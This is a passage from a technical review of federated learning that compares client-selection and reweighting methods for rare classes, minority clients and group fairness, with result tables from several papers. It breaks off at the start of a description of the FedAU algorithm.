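On CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 100, the model trained with sampled clients has an overall accuracy of 40% but almost never recognises the three rarest classes. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would think the model was mediocre and miss its failure on these classes.

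The two settings differ in more than client selection. With 50 clients instead of ten, each client holds a fifth as much data, and the researchers trained for more rounds (1,000 instead of 500 on CIFAR). The 27-point difference on the rare classes therefore combines the effects of sampling and smaller local datasets, and the experiment does not show how much each contributes.

### Scarcity and selection as causes

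Even when all ten clients take part, raising the imbalance ratio from 10 to 100 cuts accuracy on CIFAR-10's rare classes from 67.9% to 29.2%.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Federated Long-Tailed Learning*, compared how much accuracy falls when classes are imbalanced and when data is divided unevenly among clients. They trained FedAvg on CIFAR-10 with 40 clients. When the clients held similar data, overall accuracy was 93.7% with balanced classes and 73.9% at an imbalance ratio of 100. Part of this 20-point drop comes from the long-tailed dataset having only a quarter as many images. Dividing the long-tailed data unevenly (α = 0.5) lowered accuracy by only another two points, to 72.1%. In another test, every client had an imbalance ratio of 100, but the rare classes differed between clients so that the federation as a whole was balanced. Accuracy was then 84.2%, so classes that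 were rare on each client but common overall lowered it about half as much as classes that were rare everywhere.

The most direct estimate of the effect of selection comes from Chen, Wu and Ji (2024), in *Decoupled Federated Learning on Long-Tailed and Non-IID data with Feature Statistics*. They argue that random selection often misses rare classes because few clients hold them. In their method, the server estimates which classes each client holds and gives priority to clients that cover the rarest ones. After training, it also retrains the classifier, the model's last layer, on artificial examples that favour rare classes. They tested the method with and without their selection rule, using 100 clients, 20 per round and a ratio of 100:

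| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, random selection | 45.6% | 21.8% |
| Retrained classifier, random selection | 61.6% | 28.9% |
| Retrained classifier, selection by class coverage | 62.5% | 31.3% |

Retraining the classifier added 16 points on CIFAR-10 and seven on CIFAR-100, while better selection added about one and two points, respectively. The researchers give no variation between runs, so the smaller gains are uncertain. Selection may also matter more without retraining, since the two could correct some of the same problems. In a separate comparison before the retraining step, selection by class coverage converged faster and reached higher accuracy than random selection.

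Results from Yang, Chen and colleagues also indicate that selection was not the main obstacle. CReFF, which also retrains the classifier on balanced artificial data, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10's rare classes from 2.6% to 45.3% with ten of 50 clients sampled at random. The sampled clients had therefore supplied useful information about these classes, but the classifier was too biased towards common classes to use it. CLIMB, which gives more weight to clients with high losses, reached only 4.1%. This is consistent with how little a few rare examples raise a client's average loss.

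In these experiments, scarcity accounts for most of the loss and selection for a small part. But their rare classes are mostly spread over several clients, and a class that only one client holds depends much more on that client being selected. FedMS outperformed FedAvg when two clients were each the only one with a particular digit, which is one sign of this, although FedMS also changed the averaging.

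### Group fairness with full participation

Social groups are distinct from rare classes and minority clients, and a federation can treat them unequally even if every client trains in every round. Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, tested this with full participation, which ruled out uneven selection as a cause. They used US census data to predict income, health coverage or employment, with 51 clients, one for each state and one for Puerto Rico. Each client had 1,000 training records and 2,000 test records. They also trained models to predict age from photographs of celebrities, which they divided among clients at random.

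The study measured the equalised odds difference, which is the largest gap between groups in how often the model gives a positive prediction to people with the same true outcome. It averaged each state's gap over clients for three kinds of training: each client alone, all data pooled, and FedAvg.

| Task and attribute | Each client alone | Pooled data | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
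| Income, by race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
| Health coverage, by race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| Employment, by race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |
| Age from photographs, by sex | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.264 |

On the income task, joining the federation raised average accuracy from 73.8% to 78.5% but widened the gap between the sexes by more than a third. Chang and Shokri conclude that federated training can add bias beyond what training on the pooled data would produce. The table supports this for income by sex and for the photographs. On health coverage and employment, FedAvg was fairer than clients training alone and about as fair as training on the pooled data. The very large gaps by race may be partly noise, because the measure takes the largest difference between any two groups, and some groups in a state may have few people among the 2,000 test records.

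### How bias spreads through the shared model

The averages hide that federated training made the model fairer for some clients and less fair for others. Chang and Shokri call a client biased if the model it trains alone has a large fairness gap. On the income task, the more biased a client was, the more its residents gained in fairness from the federation. Most clients with little bias ended up with a less fair model than they could have trained alone.

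To trace the cause, the researchers recomputed the average in every round without one client's update and measured how the other clients' fairness gaps changed. Summed over training, these changes showed that the most biased clients made the model less fair for the others, and that this influence kept growing. The least biased clients had the opposite effect. Local training by a biased client widened the model's fairness gap and averaging then narrowed it, while the reverse happened for the least biased client.

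Much of the bias came from a small part of the network. In the income model, 104 of the 1,792 parameters acted directly on the input that recorded a person's sex, and biased clients enlarged them. When Chang and Shokri divided these parameters by ten after training, the gap between the sexes fell from 0.198 to 0.05 and accuracy fell from 78.5% to 77.9%. Multiplying them by ten raised the gap to 0.96. This remedy requires sex to be an input. If developers leave it out, the model's predictions can still depend on sex through related features, and Chang and Shokri did not test which parameters would then matter.

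These results complicate the case for more even participation, because a client that trains more often gains influence that may harm groups at other clients. A selection rule could therefore make a model more or less fair to social groups, depending on which clients it favours. Chang and Shokri did not test this, because they did not vary selection.

### Poor sensors

Differences between devices can have a similar effect. Selialia, Chandio and Anwar (2024), in *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning for Heterogeneous Devices*, also included every client in every round to avoid bias from sampling. They divided CIFAR-10 evenly among five clients and added random noise to two clients' images, as a cheap camera might. They measured recall, the share of a class's images that the model recognises, for each client's best and worst class. In the table, a higher variance means stronger noise.

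| Noise variance | Clean clients, best class | Clean clients, worst class | Noisy clients, best class | Noisy clients, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 72% | 92% | 72% |
| 0.08 | 92% | 64% | 94% | 54% |
| 0.11 | 92% | 61% | 94% | 48% |

The noise hardly affected the best class, but it cut recall on the worst class by 24 points for the noisy clients. The clean clients lost 11 points on their worst class, although their own data had not changed. Some of this loss may come from having fewer clear images to train on.

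Selialia and colleagues call this group bias, but their groups are image classes such as cats and trucks. Their experiment shows that poor sensors can widen differences between classes for all clients. This finding would apply to people only if a social group were overrepresented among owners of poor devices or among the classes that are hard to recognise, and the researchers tested neither condition.

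### Equal participation and equal accuracy

Client selection can change a group's share of the training data only if that share varies between clients. If a group makes up 5% of the patients at some hospitals and 30% at others, selection can move its share anywhere within that range but not outside it.

Giving underrepresented groups a larger share of training may not be enough to remove bias. Taik and colleagues list other sources of bias that selection leaves in place, such as faulty measurements and past discrimination recorded in the data. If doctors have often missed a disease in women, every hospital's records will contain wrong labels for women, and training on more of those records will reproduce the error.

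Taik and colleagues object to using benchmark classes as substitutes for disadvantaged people, and also to how the field defines the problem. Many papers treat the server and the clients as the only parties. When the client is a hospital, patients bear the consequences of a bad model, and a method that satisfies the hospital may not help them. They also found that almost a third of the papers they reviewed concern rewards for contribution. Some of these proposals give worse models to clients that contribute little, so an institution that serves an unusual population may get a worse model because its data are unusual, which would harm its patients or customers.

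One review found that researchers rarely connect client selection with group fairness. Only one of the group-fairness methods it covered intervened in selection. Most changed local training, often together with the server's averaging. This leaves little evidence on how the selection rules in use affect social groups. Fairness aims can also conflict. If several banks train a shared fraud detector, for example, rewarding each bank for its contribution may penalise the one with the most minority customers.

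### Do poorly served clients leave?

A common worry is that when a model works badly for some clients, they stop taking part, and it then works even worse for the similar clients that remain. Taik and colleagues describe a version of this loop where contribution scores undervalue clients with rare data, which excludes them further. They also warn that clients wrongly flagged as attackers may lose trust and withdraw. They present both effects as consequences of how these systems work but measure neither.

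The first half of the loop, in which clients leave because the model serves them badly, is an assumption. The second half has good support, since losing similar clients clearly harms those that stay. The size of the effect depends on how much loss clients will tolerate. Suppose each minority client in the running example leaves once its loss exceeds a limit, and that these limits are spread evenly between 0.40 and 0.50. At the starting loss of 0.405, 5% of them leave, which raises the loss and causes a few more to leave. The process stops when about two thirds remain, with a loss of 0.434. If the limits lie between 0.35 and 0.45 instead, 55% leave at once, the loss rises to 0.454, and the rest leave too.

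Clients may not react like this. Phones train in the background, so a dissatisfied owner seems more likely to stop using the app than to withdraw from training. Institutions can compare the shared model with their own, but the comparison often gives them a reason to stay. In Chang and Shokri's income experiment, almost every state got a more accurate model from the federation, including states whose residents got a less fair one. The people harmed by an unfair model also don't decide whether the institution takes part.

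Clients may also lose little by withdrawing if they can still use the model. Yuan and colleagues suggest showing clients the participation gap as a reason to join, but a benefit of 0.3 to 3 accuracy points may not persuade many. The benefit could be much larger for a minority client, but only if its updates are weighted heavily enough to change the model.

### Harm in deployed systems

No published account of a large deployment shows client selection harming a group of users. Bonawitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they had not seen biased participation cause a problem in Google's system. The closest evidence is the loss that Huba and colleagues measured for heavy users when Meta's system over-selected phones. They measured it on real devices, but in a comparison of training methods rather than in a released product.

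Such harm may still have occurred. As Taik and colleagues note, the server usually has no access to people's protected attributes or to what happens to them after the model makes a prediction. To trace a harm to selection, an operator would need to train the model with and without the selection rule and compare the results for each group. Huba and colleagues could do this for heavy users because the amount of data on a phone is easy to count. Ethnicity and income are much harder to record without undermining the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect.

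## Sampling rules that bring minority clients back in

A server can help minority clients by selecting them differently or by giving their updates more weight in the average. Some selection rules divide the places in each round among different kinds of client. Others choose clients whose combined examples match a target mix of classes, or guarantee each client a minimum number of turns during training. Most experiments with these rules report only average accuracy on shared test data, so they do not show whether the worst-served clients gained.

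### One client from each cluster

In the running example, a third of rounds under random selection include no minority client. *Clustered Sampling* reduces this randomness while staying unbiased. The server forms m clusters, one for each place in the round, and draws one client from each. A client can belong to more than one cluster. If r_jk is the chance that the draw from cluster j picks client k, two conditions must hold:

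- For each cluster, the values of r_jk add up to 1 over all clients.
- For each client, the values of r_jk add up to m × p_k over all clusters.

The plain average of the returned models then gives client k an expected weight of p_k. The server can form the clusters by dataset size or by the similarity of the clients' models. Both methods lowered the variance of the clients' weights, and training on uneven data converged faster and more smoothly.

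The benefit to a minority depends on its size. Suppose the server trains 10 of 100 equally large clients per round and puts similar clients in the same cluster:

| Similar minority clients | Rounds that include one, random selection | Rounds that include one, clustered sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 100% |
| 3 | 27% | 30% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Ten similar clients fill a whole cluster, so the server draws exactly one of them each round. Three similar clients share their cluster with seven others, and a sole maverick shares one with nine others. The scheme cannot select any of these clients more often, because unbiasedness fixes a client's expected number of places at m × p_k.

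In the running example, clustered sampling removes the fluctuation in w caused by sampling but does not change the target model, so the minority's loss stays at about 0.405.

### Choosing clients that represent the others

DivFL, a rule from 2022, skips explicit clusters and looks for a few clients whose gradients can stand in for everyone's. *Overcome Modal Bias in Multi-modal Federated Learning via Balanced Modality Selection* (2024) explains the principle. The server matches each client to the most similar selected client and tries to minimise the total mismatch:

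G(S) = Σ min ‖g_i − g_j‖, summed over all clients i, with the minimum taken over the selected clients j in S

Here g_i is client i's gradient. Finding the best set is too slow when there are many clients, so the server builds the set greedily, each time adding the client that reduces G most. This works well because the problem is submodular, meaning an added client helps less as the set grows.

In the running example with two places, the server picks one majority and one minority client, and G falls to zero. The result then depends on how the server weights the two clients. *Emulating Full Participation* weights each selected client by the number of clients it represents, here 90 and 10, which reproduces the full gradient and leads to w = 0.1. A plain average would weight the two clients equally and lead to w = 0.5. The minority takes part in every round in both cases, but its loss is 0.405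 with the 90 and 10 weights and 0.125 with the plain average.

The server may not pick a minority client at all if there are more groups than places. Selecting a lone maverick reduces G only by that client's own mismatch, whereas selecting one client from an uncovered group of 20 reduces the mismatch of all 20. The maverick would be chosen first only if it were about 20 times as far from the selected clients as the group's members are.

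The 2024 survey *Exploring the Practicality of Federated Learning* reports that DivFL converged faster and more fairly than earlier methods. *Emulating Full Participation*, however, tested DivFL on Fashion-MNIST with 100 clients, two classes per client and five clients per round. From round 55, DivFL picked the same five clients for nearly 250 rounds, and its accuracy was among the worst of the rules tested. Choosing representative clients in each round therefore does not guarantee that the others ever take part. *Submodular Maximization Approaches for Equitable Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2024) uses each client's loss to modify the objective, so the choice no longer depends on gradients alone.

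### Clusters first, then high losses

Ranking by loss can fill a round with similar clients. FedLECC, the rule that Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues propose, uses clusters to prevent this.

1. Before training, each client sends the server a histogram with the share of each class in its data.
2. The server measures the Hellinger distance between every pair of histograms, which is 0 for identical histograms and 1 for histograms with no class in common. It groups similar clients into clusters and keeps these throughout training.
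3. In each round, every client reports its local loss.
4. The server ranks the clusters by average loss and takes the top J.
5. From each of these it trains the m/J clients with the highest losses, rounded up. If a cluster is too small, high-loss clients from the next clusters take the remaining places.

The researchers' earlier-mentioned comparison of FedAvg and power-of-choice under severe label skew also included FedLECC. Accuracy after 150 rounds was as follows:

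| Rule | MNIST, 100 clients | MNIST, 250 clients | Fashion-MNIST, 100 clients | Fashion-MNIST, 300 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 68.1% | 74.5% | 56.5% | 63.4% |
| Clusters, fastest clients (HACCS) | 62.5% | 53.5% | 60.8% | 65.8% |
| Power-of-choice | 67.3% | 71.9% | 60.5% | 66.8% |
| FedLECC | 70.2% | 77.2% | 62.9% | 67.5% |

FedLECC had the highest average accuracy in all four settings, but its lead over power-of-choice ranged from 0.7 to 5.3 points, with standard deviations of 2 to 3 points. Clustering alone did not help on MNIST, where HACCS scored well below FedAvg. The paper gives no results for individual clients or classes.

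A minority client can lose its advantage if the server puts it in the wrong cluster. Suppose a clinic with a rare disease has a loss of 2.0 and shares a cluster with nine clients that each have a loss of 0.2. The cluster's average is 0.38, so it ranks below a cluster in which every client has a loss of 0.5. In a cluster of its own, the clinic would probably rank first. The clusters never change, so a mistake at the start lasts throughout training. FedLECC also needs a current loss from every client in every round, which is realistic for 20 hospitals but not for a million phones.

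### Mixing different kinds of imbalance

FedDiverse, Németh and colleagues' rule, selects a mix of clients whose data are unbalanced in different ways. Each client sends three numbers between 0 and 1. The first measures how unevenly its classes are represented, and the second does the same for an attribute that should not matter, such as a photograph's background. The third measures how strongly class and attribute go together.

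The server selects clients in groups of three. It draws the first at random, favouring clients with a strong link between class and attribute. The second is the client whose three numbers differ most from the first client's, and the third is the client that best supplies the kind of imbalance still missing. The server starts the next group with a different kind of imbalance.

As in the WaterBirds test of power-of-choice, the researchers measured accuracy on the worst combination of class and attribute. They selected 9 of 24 to 30 clients per round, or 12 of 100 in one dataset, and averaged over three runs:

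| Rule | WaterBirds | Other six datasets, difference from random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.4% | – |
| Round robin (strict turns) | 41.2% | −1.4 to +1.5 points |
| Clusters by gradient (HCSFed) | 41.7% | −1.5 to +1.6 points |
| Power-of-choice | 56.8% | −0.5 to +2.9 points |
| FedDiverse | 54.1% | +1.4 to +4.3 points |

FedDiverse beat random selection on all seven datasets, although many of the gains are close to the variation between runs. The large gain on WaterBirds fits the rule's purpose, since most clients there share one misleading pattern and only a few can correct it. Power-of-choice did slightly better on WaterBirds using only the clients' losses as information about their data. Selecting clients in strict rotation or clustering them by gradient did not help the worst group on that dataset.

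These groups are combinations of class and background, not clients or people. For social groups, *Fair Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Bouzamoucha, Ktata and Zhioua, 2025) used a bandit rule that selects clients partly by fairness measures each client computes on its own data, and that also explores underrepresented clients. They report less bias and slightly better accuracy.

Sending three numbers is more private than sending class counts, but it gives the server less information. A client with 90% landbirds and one with 90% waterbirds both have a class imbalance of 0.53, so the server cannot tell which one has the class it lacks. Clients must also estimate the attribute themselves by training small extra models before selection starts. On WaterBirds, knowing the attribute exactly would have raised worst-group accuracy from 54.1% to 58.9%.

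### Matching the classes in a round to a target

If the server knows which classes each client holds, it can choose clients whose data complement each other. Lutz, Steidl and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Federated Learning with FedEntOpt*, do this with Shannon entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally common:

entropy = −Σ q_c log₂ q_c, summed over all classes c

where q_c is the share of class c in the selected clients' combined data. Their rule works as follows.

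1. Before training, each client sends the server its number of examples of each class.
2. In each round, the server picks the first client at random.
3. It adds the client whose counts, combined with those of the clients already chosen, give the highest entropy. It repeats this until it has m clients.
4. It puts every selected client in a buffer that holds the last Q selections, and it cannot choose a client that is in the buffer.

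With ten classes, the highest possible entropy is 3.32, and any value above log₂ 9 = 3.17 means all ten classes are present. When each client held two CIFAR-10 classes and ten clients trained per round, the average entropy was above 3.17.

The buffer is essential. Lutz and colleagues also tested an older rule that matches class mixes but keeps choosing the same clients. On CIFAR-10 with strong skew, its accuracy was 34.8%, compared with 46.6% for FedAvg and 52.8% for FedEntOpt. The researchers attribute the older rule's poor result to overfitting.

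The buffer also limits how often FedEntOpt can select a maverick. With 100 clients, ten places per round and the buffer sizes that worked best, 50 and 70 clients, a maverick can train at most once every six or eight rounds, respectively. Under random selection, it would train once every ten rounds on average.

| Dataset and clients | Data split | Clients per round | FedAvg | FedEntOpt | FedEntOpt, noisy counts |
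|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100 | α = 0.1 | 10 | 46.6% | 52.8% | 52.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 | Two classes each | 10 | 51.6% | 53.5% | 53.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 | Three classes each | 4 | 52.8% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| CINIC-10, 200 | α = 0.1 | 20 | 37.8% | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| CINIC-10, 200 | Two classes each | 20 | 40.9% | 41.4% | 42.1% |
| CINIC-10, 200 | Three classes each | 8 | 43.2% | 44.0% | 44.8% |

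CINIC-10 is a larger dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. The gains in average accuracy range from 0.5 to 6.2 points and are largest where the skew is strongest. Lutz and colleagues do not report accuracy per client or per class. All classes in these datasets are equally common overall, so a balanced round has the same class mix as the federation, and the results do not show what the rule does for a class that is rare everywhere.

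### The federation's own mix or a balanced one

When some classes are rare overall, the server has to choose whether each round should resemble the whole federation's class mix or have equal numbers of every class. Düsing and Cimiano (2025) tested both targets in *Distribution-Controlled Client Selection to Improve Federated Learning Strategies*. Their server draws ten clients at random, then adds up to five more, each time choosing the client that brings the round's class totals closest to the target. It measures closeness by cosine distance, which is 0 when two mixes have the same proportions.

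The choice of target matters greatly for a maverick. Suppose one of 100 equally large clients holds all the data of a class that makes up 1% of the federation, nine other classes make up 11% each, and a round has 15 places. Assume that the other selected clients cover the nine common classes evenly. The distances to the two targets are then:

| Round | Distance to the federation's mix | Distance to a balanced mix |
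|---|---|---|
| Without the maverick | 0.0005 | 0.051 |
| With the maverick | 0.016 | 0.006 |

If the target is the federation's mix, the server doesn't add the maverick, because as one of 15 clients it would raise the rare class to 6.7% of the round's data. The maverick then takes part only when drawn at random, in 10% of rounds. If the target is balanced, the server adds the maverick in almost every round. The balanced target therefore biases selection toward rare classes. Matching the federation's mix can exclude the classes that are hardest to represent with a few clients.

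In their main experiment, Düsing and Cimiano divided MNIST and CovType, a two-class tabular dataset, among 100 clients and trained for 100 rounds. They measured weighted F1, which, unlike macro F1, weights each class by its number of test examples. In the rows labelled "skew between clients", the classes are divided very unevenly among clients (α = 0.1). For the rows labelled "rare classes overall", they first removed many examples of some classes, then divided the data less unevenly.

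| Setting | FedAvg, ten clients | Federation's mix | Balanced mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, skew between clients | 0.501 | 0.712 | 0.778 |
| CovType, skew between clients | 0.561 | 0.622 | 0.645 |
| MNIST, rare classes overall | 0.767 | 0.813 | 0.799 |
| CovType, rare classes overall | 0.657 | 0.724 | 0.660 |

The balanced target worked better when classes were unevenly divided between clients, and the federation's mix worked better when some classes were rare overall. The second result is surprising because the researchers removed examples only from the training data, so the test data kept their original proportions. The balanced target may have done worse there because balancing the rounds meant repeatedly choosing the few clients with rare classes. The paper doesn't report accuracy for the rare classes, so it doesn't show which target serves them better.

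Part of these gains comes from training up to 15 clients instead of ten. In a test with moderate skew, adding five random clients also improved the results, but less than adding five chosen ones did.

### Quotas and virtual queues

Quotas guarantee that each client takes part at some minimum rate. *An Efficiency-boosting Client Selection Scheme for Federated Learning with Fairness Guarantee* (2020) introduced RBCS-F, which combines a quota with a preference for fast clients. According to *Fairness-Aware Client Selection for Federated Learning* (2023), the guaranteed rate η is the same for every client. The server enforces it with virtual queues, which count how many turns each client is short of that rate.

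1. The server estimates each client's training time from earlier rounds.
2. Every client's queue starts at zero. After each round, the queue grows by η, and it falls by 1 if the client took part. It never drops below zero.
3. The server selects clients by weighing the length of the round, multiplied by a factor V, against the selected clients' queues. A long queue can therefore outweigh slowness.

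Suppose η is 0.05 and a slow client is selected only when its queue reaches 2. It waits 40 rounds for its first turn. Its queue then falls to 1.05 and needs 19 more rounds to reach 2 again, so from then on the client trains once every 20 rounds, which is the promised 5% rate. But if training stops after 50 rounds, the client has taken part only once, a rate of 2%. A larger V lengthens the initial wait. The 2020 experiments, with about eight clients per round, show the same trade-off. RBCS-F took less time than random selection for the same number of rounds, and a higher V made it faster, but participation took longer to even out.

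A quota restores minority clients' participation rates but not their influence. If every client in the running example participates equally often, the server returns to w = 0.1, where the minority's loss is 0.405. If the server weights models by dataset size, small clients also have less influence than large ones that participate equally often.

The best available evidence on this point comes from the results for clients taking strict turns on Németh and colleagues' datasets, because they include accuracy for the worst-performing group. Perfectly even participation gave the same worst-group accuracy as random selection, within the variation between runs. Random selection was already fairly even, so this result does not show that quotas are useless. Quotas matter most when devices' speed or availability would otherwise exclude some clients.

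### Selection by age

A client's age of information (AoI) is the number of rounds since it last trained. In *Balancing Client Participation in Federated Learning Using AoI*, Javani and Wang (2025) let each client decide whether to take part, with a probability that depends on its AoI. They aim to make the gaps between a client's turns as regular as possible.

When 15 of 100 clients train in each round, the average gap between a client's turns is 100/15, or about 6.7 rounds. Javani and Wang prove that this gap varies least when a client sits out five rounds after training, takes part in the sixth with a probability of one third, and otherwise takes part in the seventh. The variance is then 0.22, against 37.8 under random selection. The exploration term in UCB-CS also favours clients that have waited a long time, but it does not guarantee them a turn.

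Regular gaps should help a maverick more than an ordinary client, because no other client can keep the model from forgetting its class. Under random selection with these numbers, a client has about a 4% chance of missing any given 20 consecutive rounds. Under the optimal schedule, it never waits more than seven rounds for its next turn. The experiments did not test this, since they report only the number of rounds to a target accuracy:

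| Dataset and target | Similar data: random | Similar data: age-based | Uneven data: random | Uneven data: age-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 97% | 45 | 39 | 99 | 91 |
| CIFAR-10, 75% | 108 | 95 | 261 | 239 |
| CIFAR-100, 30% | 154 | 139 | 93 | 87 |

The age-based rule needed 10% to 13% fewer rounds when clients held similar data and 6% to 8% fewer when their data differed. The gains were larger when there were no minority clients to bring back, so the benefit seems to come from more regular training in general.

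Javani and Wang also report that their age-based rule cuts the total variance of the clients' weights from 0.204 to 0.055. Most of this reduction comes from giving all selected clients equal weight, whereas the random rule weights them by dataset size. By the paper's formula, random selection with equal weights would have a variance of 1/15 − 1/100, or about 0.057.

Equal weights can also hurt a maverick with a lot of data. In the earlier case of 50 clients and one maverick with 6.6 times as much data as any other client, the maverick holds 12% of the data but would get only 2% of the weight.

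### Equal turns for similar clients

*Emulating Full Participation* argues that a uniform quota wastes places on clients that add little. Its rule, LongFed, requires only that clients with similar data take part about equally often. If the squared distance between two clients' gradients is at most ε, their participation rates may differ by at most δ. Virtual queues enforce this over time. In each round, the server chooses clients by combining the queues with DivFL's measure of how well a set represents all clients, using a factor between 0 and 1 to balance the two.

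The researchers compared LongFed with other rules on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 100 clients. They selected ten clients per round when each client had one class, and five when each had two classes or a milder skew (α = 0.8). On Fashion-MNIST with one class per client, LongFed's accuracy was about 20% higher than that of the earlier rules, excluding DivFL. In the other two splits, it was about 8% higher. LongFed came close to training with every client in all of these tests. DivFL matched LongFed in three of the six uneven settings and was clearly worse in the other three.

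They also added a uniform quota to Active FL, power-of-choice and DivFL in the split with two classes per client. On CIFAR-10, the quota made participation more even but lowered the accuracy of all three. On Fashion-MNIST, it lowered power-of-choice's accuracy, left Active FL's about the same and slightly improved DivFL's, probably because it kept DivFL from repeatedly selecting the same five clients.

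LongFed's fairness condition does not protect a client that resembles no other. The condition compares similar clients, so it holds even if the server never selects this one. The paper's measure of unfairness has the same gap, because it compares each client's number of turns with the average for similar clients. Such a client depends entirely on the representation part of the rule, in which one client counts for little. The researchers also observed that the fairness condition alone can lead the server to choose clients from only one cluster.

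LongFed also needs a gradient from every client in the first round, and later it updates only the distances between clients that train together. Choosing the clients took about half a millisecond of each round, which lasted roughly two seconds.

### Fairer selection on volatile devices

Guaranteeing slow devices a turn can lengthen training. Zaland and colleagues measured this in their simulation, which selected 40% of 50 clients per round. They compared random selection and selection of the fastest devices with two fairness rules. RBFF divides a device's speed by one plus the number of rounds in which it has trained. RBCSF, a simplified relative of RBCS-F, subtracts a multiple of that round count from the speed. They tested a stable setting with fixed speeds and a volatile one in which each device got a new random speed every round.

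The results below are for EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, with two classes per client. Time is in thousands of seconds.

| Rule | Stable: accuracy | Stable: time | Stable: Jain's index | Volatile: accuracy | Volatile: time | Volatile: Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 31.6% | 25.5 | 0.973 | 38.2% | 26.3 | 0.969 |
| Fastest processors | 29.7% | 17.5 | 0.400 | 36.3% | 19.2 | 0.973 |
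| RBFF | 35.0% | 24.0 | 0.873 | 38.6% | 22.9 | 0.994 |
| RBCSF | 29.9% | 26.6 | 0.726 | 37.9% | 22.3 | 0.989 |

On volatile devices, RBFF took longer than choosing the fastest processors on EMNIST (about 20%) and Fashion-MNIST (7% to 9%), but about the same time on CIFAR-10. It was 5% to 20% faster than random selection on all three datasets. Fairer selection therefore slows training compared with a purely speed-based rule, but not compared with the usual random one. Zaland and colleagues stress the slowdown in their abstract, but in their conclusion they emphasise that fairness and good performance are compatible.

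The volatile setting hardly tests the problem that quotas are meant to solve. Every device draws a new speed from the same range each round, so no device stays slow for long, and choosing the fastest gives a Jain's index of 0.97 without any fairness rule. The stable setting is closer to real phones, which differ persistently because an old phone is slow every day. In that setting, the fairness rules made participation more even but lengthened training. Their effect on accuracy remains uncertain, because accuracy was a few points higher in some cases and lower in others, and the tables don't show variation between runs. The study does not report accuracy for individual clients.

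### Privacy and honesty of reported class counts

FedLECC, FedEntOpt and the matching rule of Düsing and Cimiano have the same privacy problem as FedEMD, because they also rely on information that clients disclose about their classes.

Lutz and colleagues tested differential privacy as a defence. Each client adds random noise to its counts before sending them, so that the server cannot tell whether any single example is present. At the strength they tested, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of about 2.8. Accuracy hardly changed, and in some settings it rose, as the table for FedEntOpt shows. But this protects individual examples, not the client as a whole. If a clinic has 250 patients with a disease, the server still receives a number close to 250. If it has three, the noise is about as large as the count, which hides the disease but also makes it harder for a rule that looks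 for rare classes to find the clinic.

Düsing and Cimiano use secure aggregation, a protocol in which clients mask their counts so that the server sees only the sum. However, their server adds clients one at a time and sends each new total to all inactive clients. Anyone who sees two successive totals can subtract them to recover the added client's counts. Adding several clients at once would hide individual counts better, but the server would have to choose them without updating the total in between.

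Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues suggest, as future work, combining FedLECC with differential privacy or secure computation, in which clients jointly calculate a result without showing each other their inputs. FedLECC must compare every pair of histograms, so a secure sum over all clients would not be enough.

Clients can also lie. Düsing and Cimiano have each inactive client compute its own distance to the target, and they acknowledge that a malicious client could report a very small distance to be selected often. Under FedEntOpt, a client could send a false histogram that claims a rare class, which would make it look valuable whenever that class is missing from the round. The buffer limits how often this succeeds but does not detect the lie. The server could compare a client's update with its claimed classes, but it should expect unusual updates from honest mavericks too.

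Quotas and age-based rules avoid this problem because they need no information about classes, and the server can count each client's turns itself. In Javani and Wang's decentralised version, however, the server relies on each client to follow the schedule, so a client could volunteer more often than its age allows unless the server checks.

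## Reweighting updates and changing the objective

A server that cannot control which clients take part can still decide how much each update counts. It can give more weight to clients that rarely participate, which undoes the bias from uneven participation. It can also train for a different objective that gives badly served clients more weight than their share of the data. In the running example, undoing the bias completely returns the minority's loss to 0.405, still 81 times the majority's, and lowering it further requires a different objective.

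### Dividing by the chance of taking part

Let r_k be the chance that client k takes part in a round, and let Δ_k be the change that its local training makes to the model. The server adds up (p_k / r_k) Δ_k over the participants. Averaged over many rounds, client k contributes r_k × (p_k / r_k) Δ_k = p_k Δ_k, as it would under full participation. Wang and Ji prove that if clients take part independently and the server multiplies client k's update by a constant ω_k, training as a whole minimises the sum of the local losses weighted by ω_k r_k. Setting ω_k proportional to 1/r_k therefore cancels the participation rates.

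Suppose that majority clients in the running example take part in 10% of rounds and minority clients in 5%. The weights are 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 for a majority client and 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 for a minority client. If each participant moves a fraction η of the way to its own optimum, the expected change in w is

η × [90 × 0.1 × 0.1 × (0 − w) + 10 × 0.05 × 0.2 × (1 − w)] = η(0.1 − w)

This is zero at w = 0.1, the global optimum, whereas plain averaging settles near 0.053. The server has to weight the clients' changes rather than their models, because the weights add up to one only on average. In a round where the weights added up to 0.8, a weighted sum of models would shrink every parameter by a fifth.

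The correction becomes noisy when a client rarely takes part. If each minority client takes part in one round in 1,000, its updates get a weight of 10. Suppose every participant moves a tenth of the way to its optimum. A minority client that starts from w = 0.1 changes w by 0.09, the server multiplies this by ten, and w jumps to 1.0. This happens about once in 100 rounds, and in between the majority pulls w back towards zero. The average of w is 0.1, but the model is seldom near it. The correction lowers the minority's loss from 0.499 to 0.427 but raises the average loss from 0.050 to about 0.067. Steps a tenth as long reduce the average loss to 0.047 but make training roughly ten times as slow.

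Reweighting can't help a client that has no chance of being selected, because the server has no update from it to multiply. If the ten minority clients never take part, w ends at 0 under any weighting. Phone federations are close to this case, because most phones never train a given model. Wang and Ji cite a proof that, if each client takes part only once, no algorithm can reach the original objective without extra information. They suggest that phones of the same model in the same area could share one estimated participation rate. The phones that take part would then represent the absent ones, which works only if the two groups have similar data.

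### Estimating unknown rates with FedAU

Servers rarely know r_k in advance. FedAU, Wang and Ji's algorithm, lets each client estimate its own weight.

1. The client counts the rounds since it last took part.
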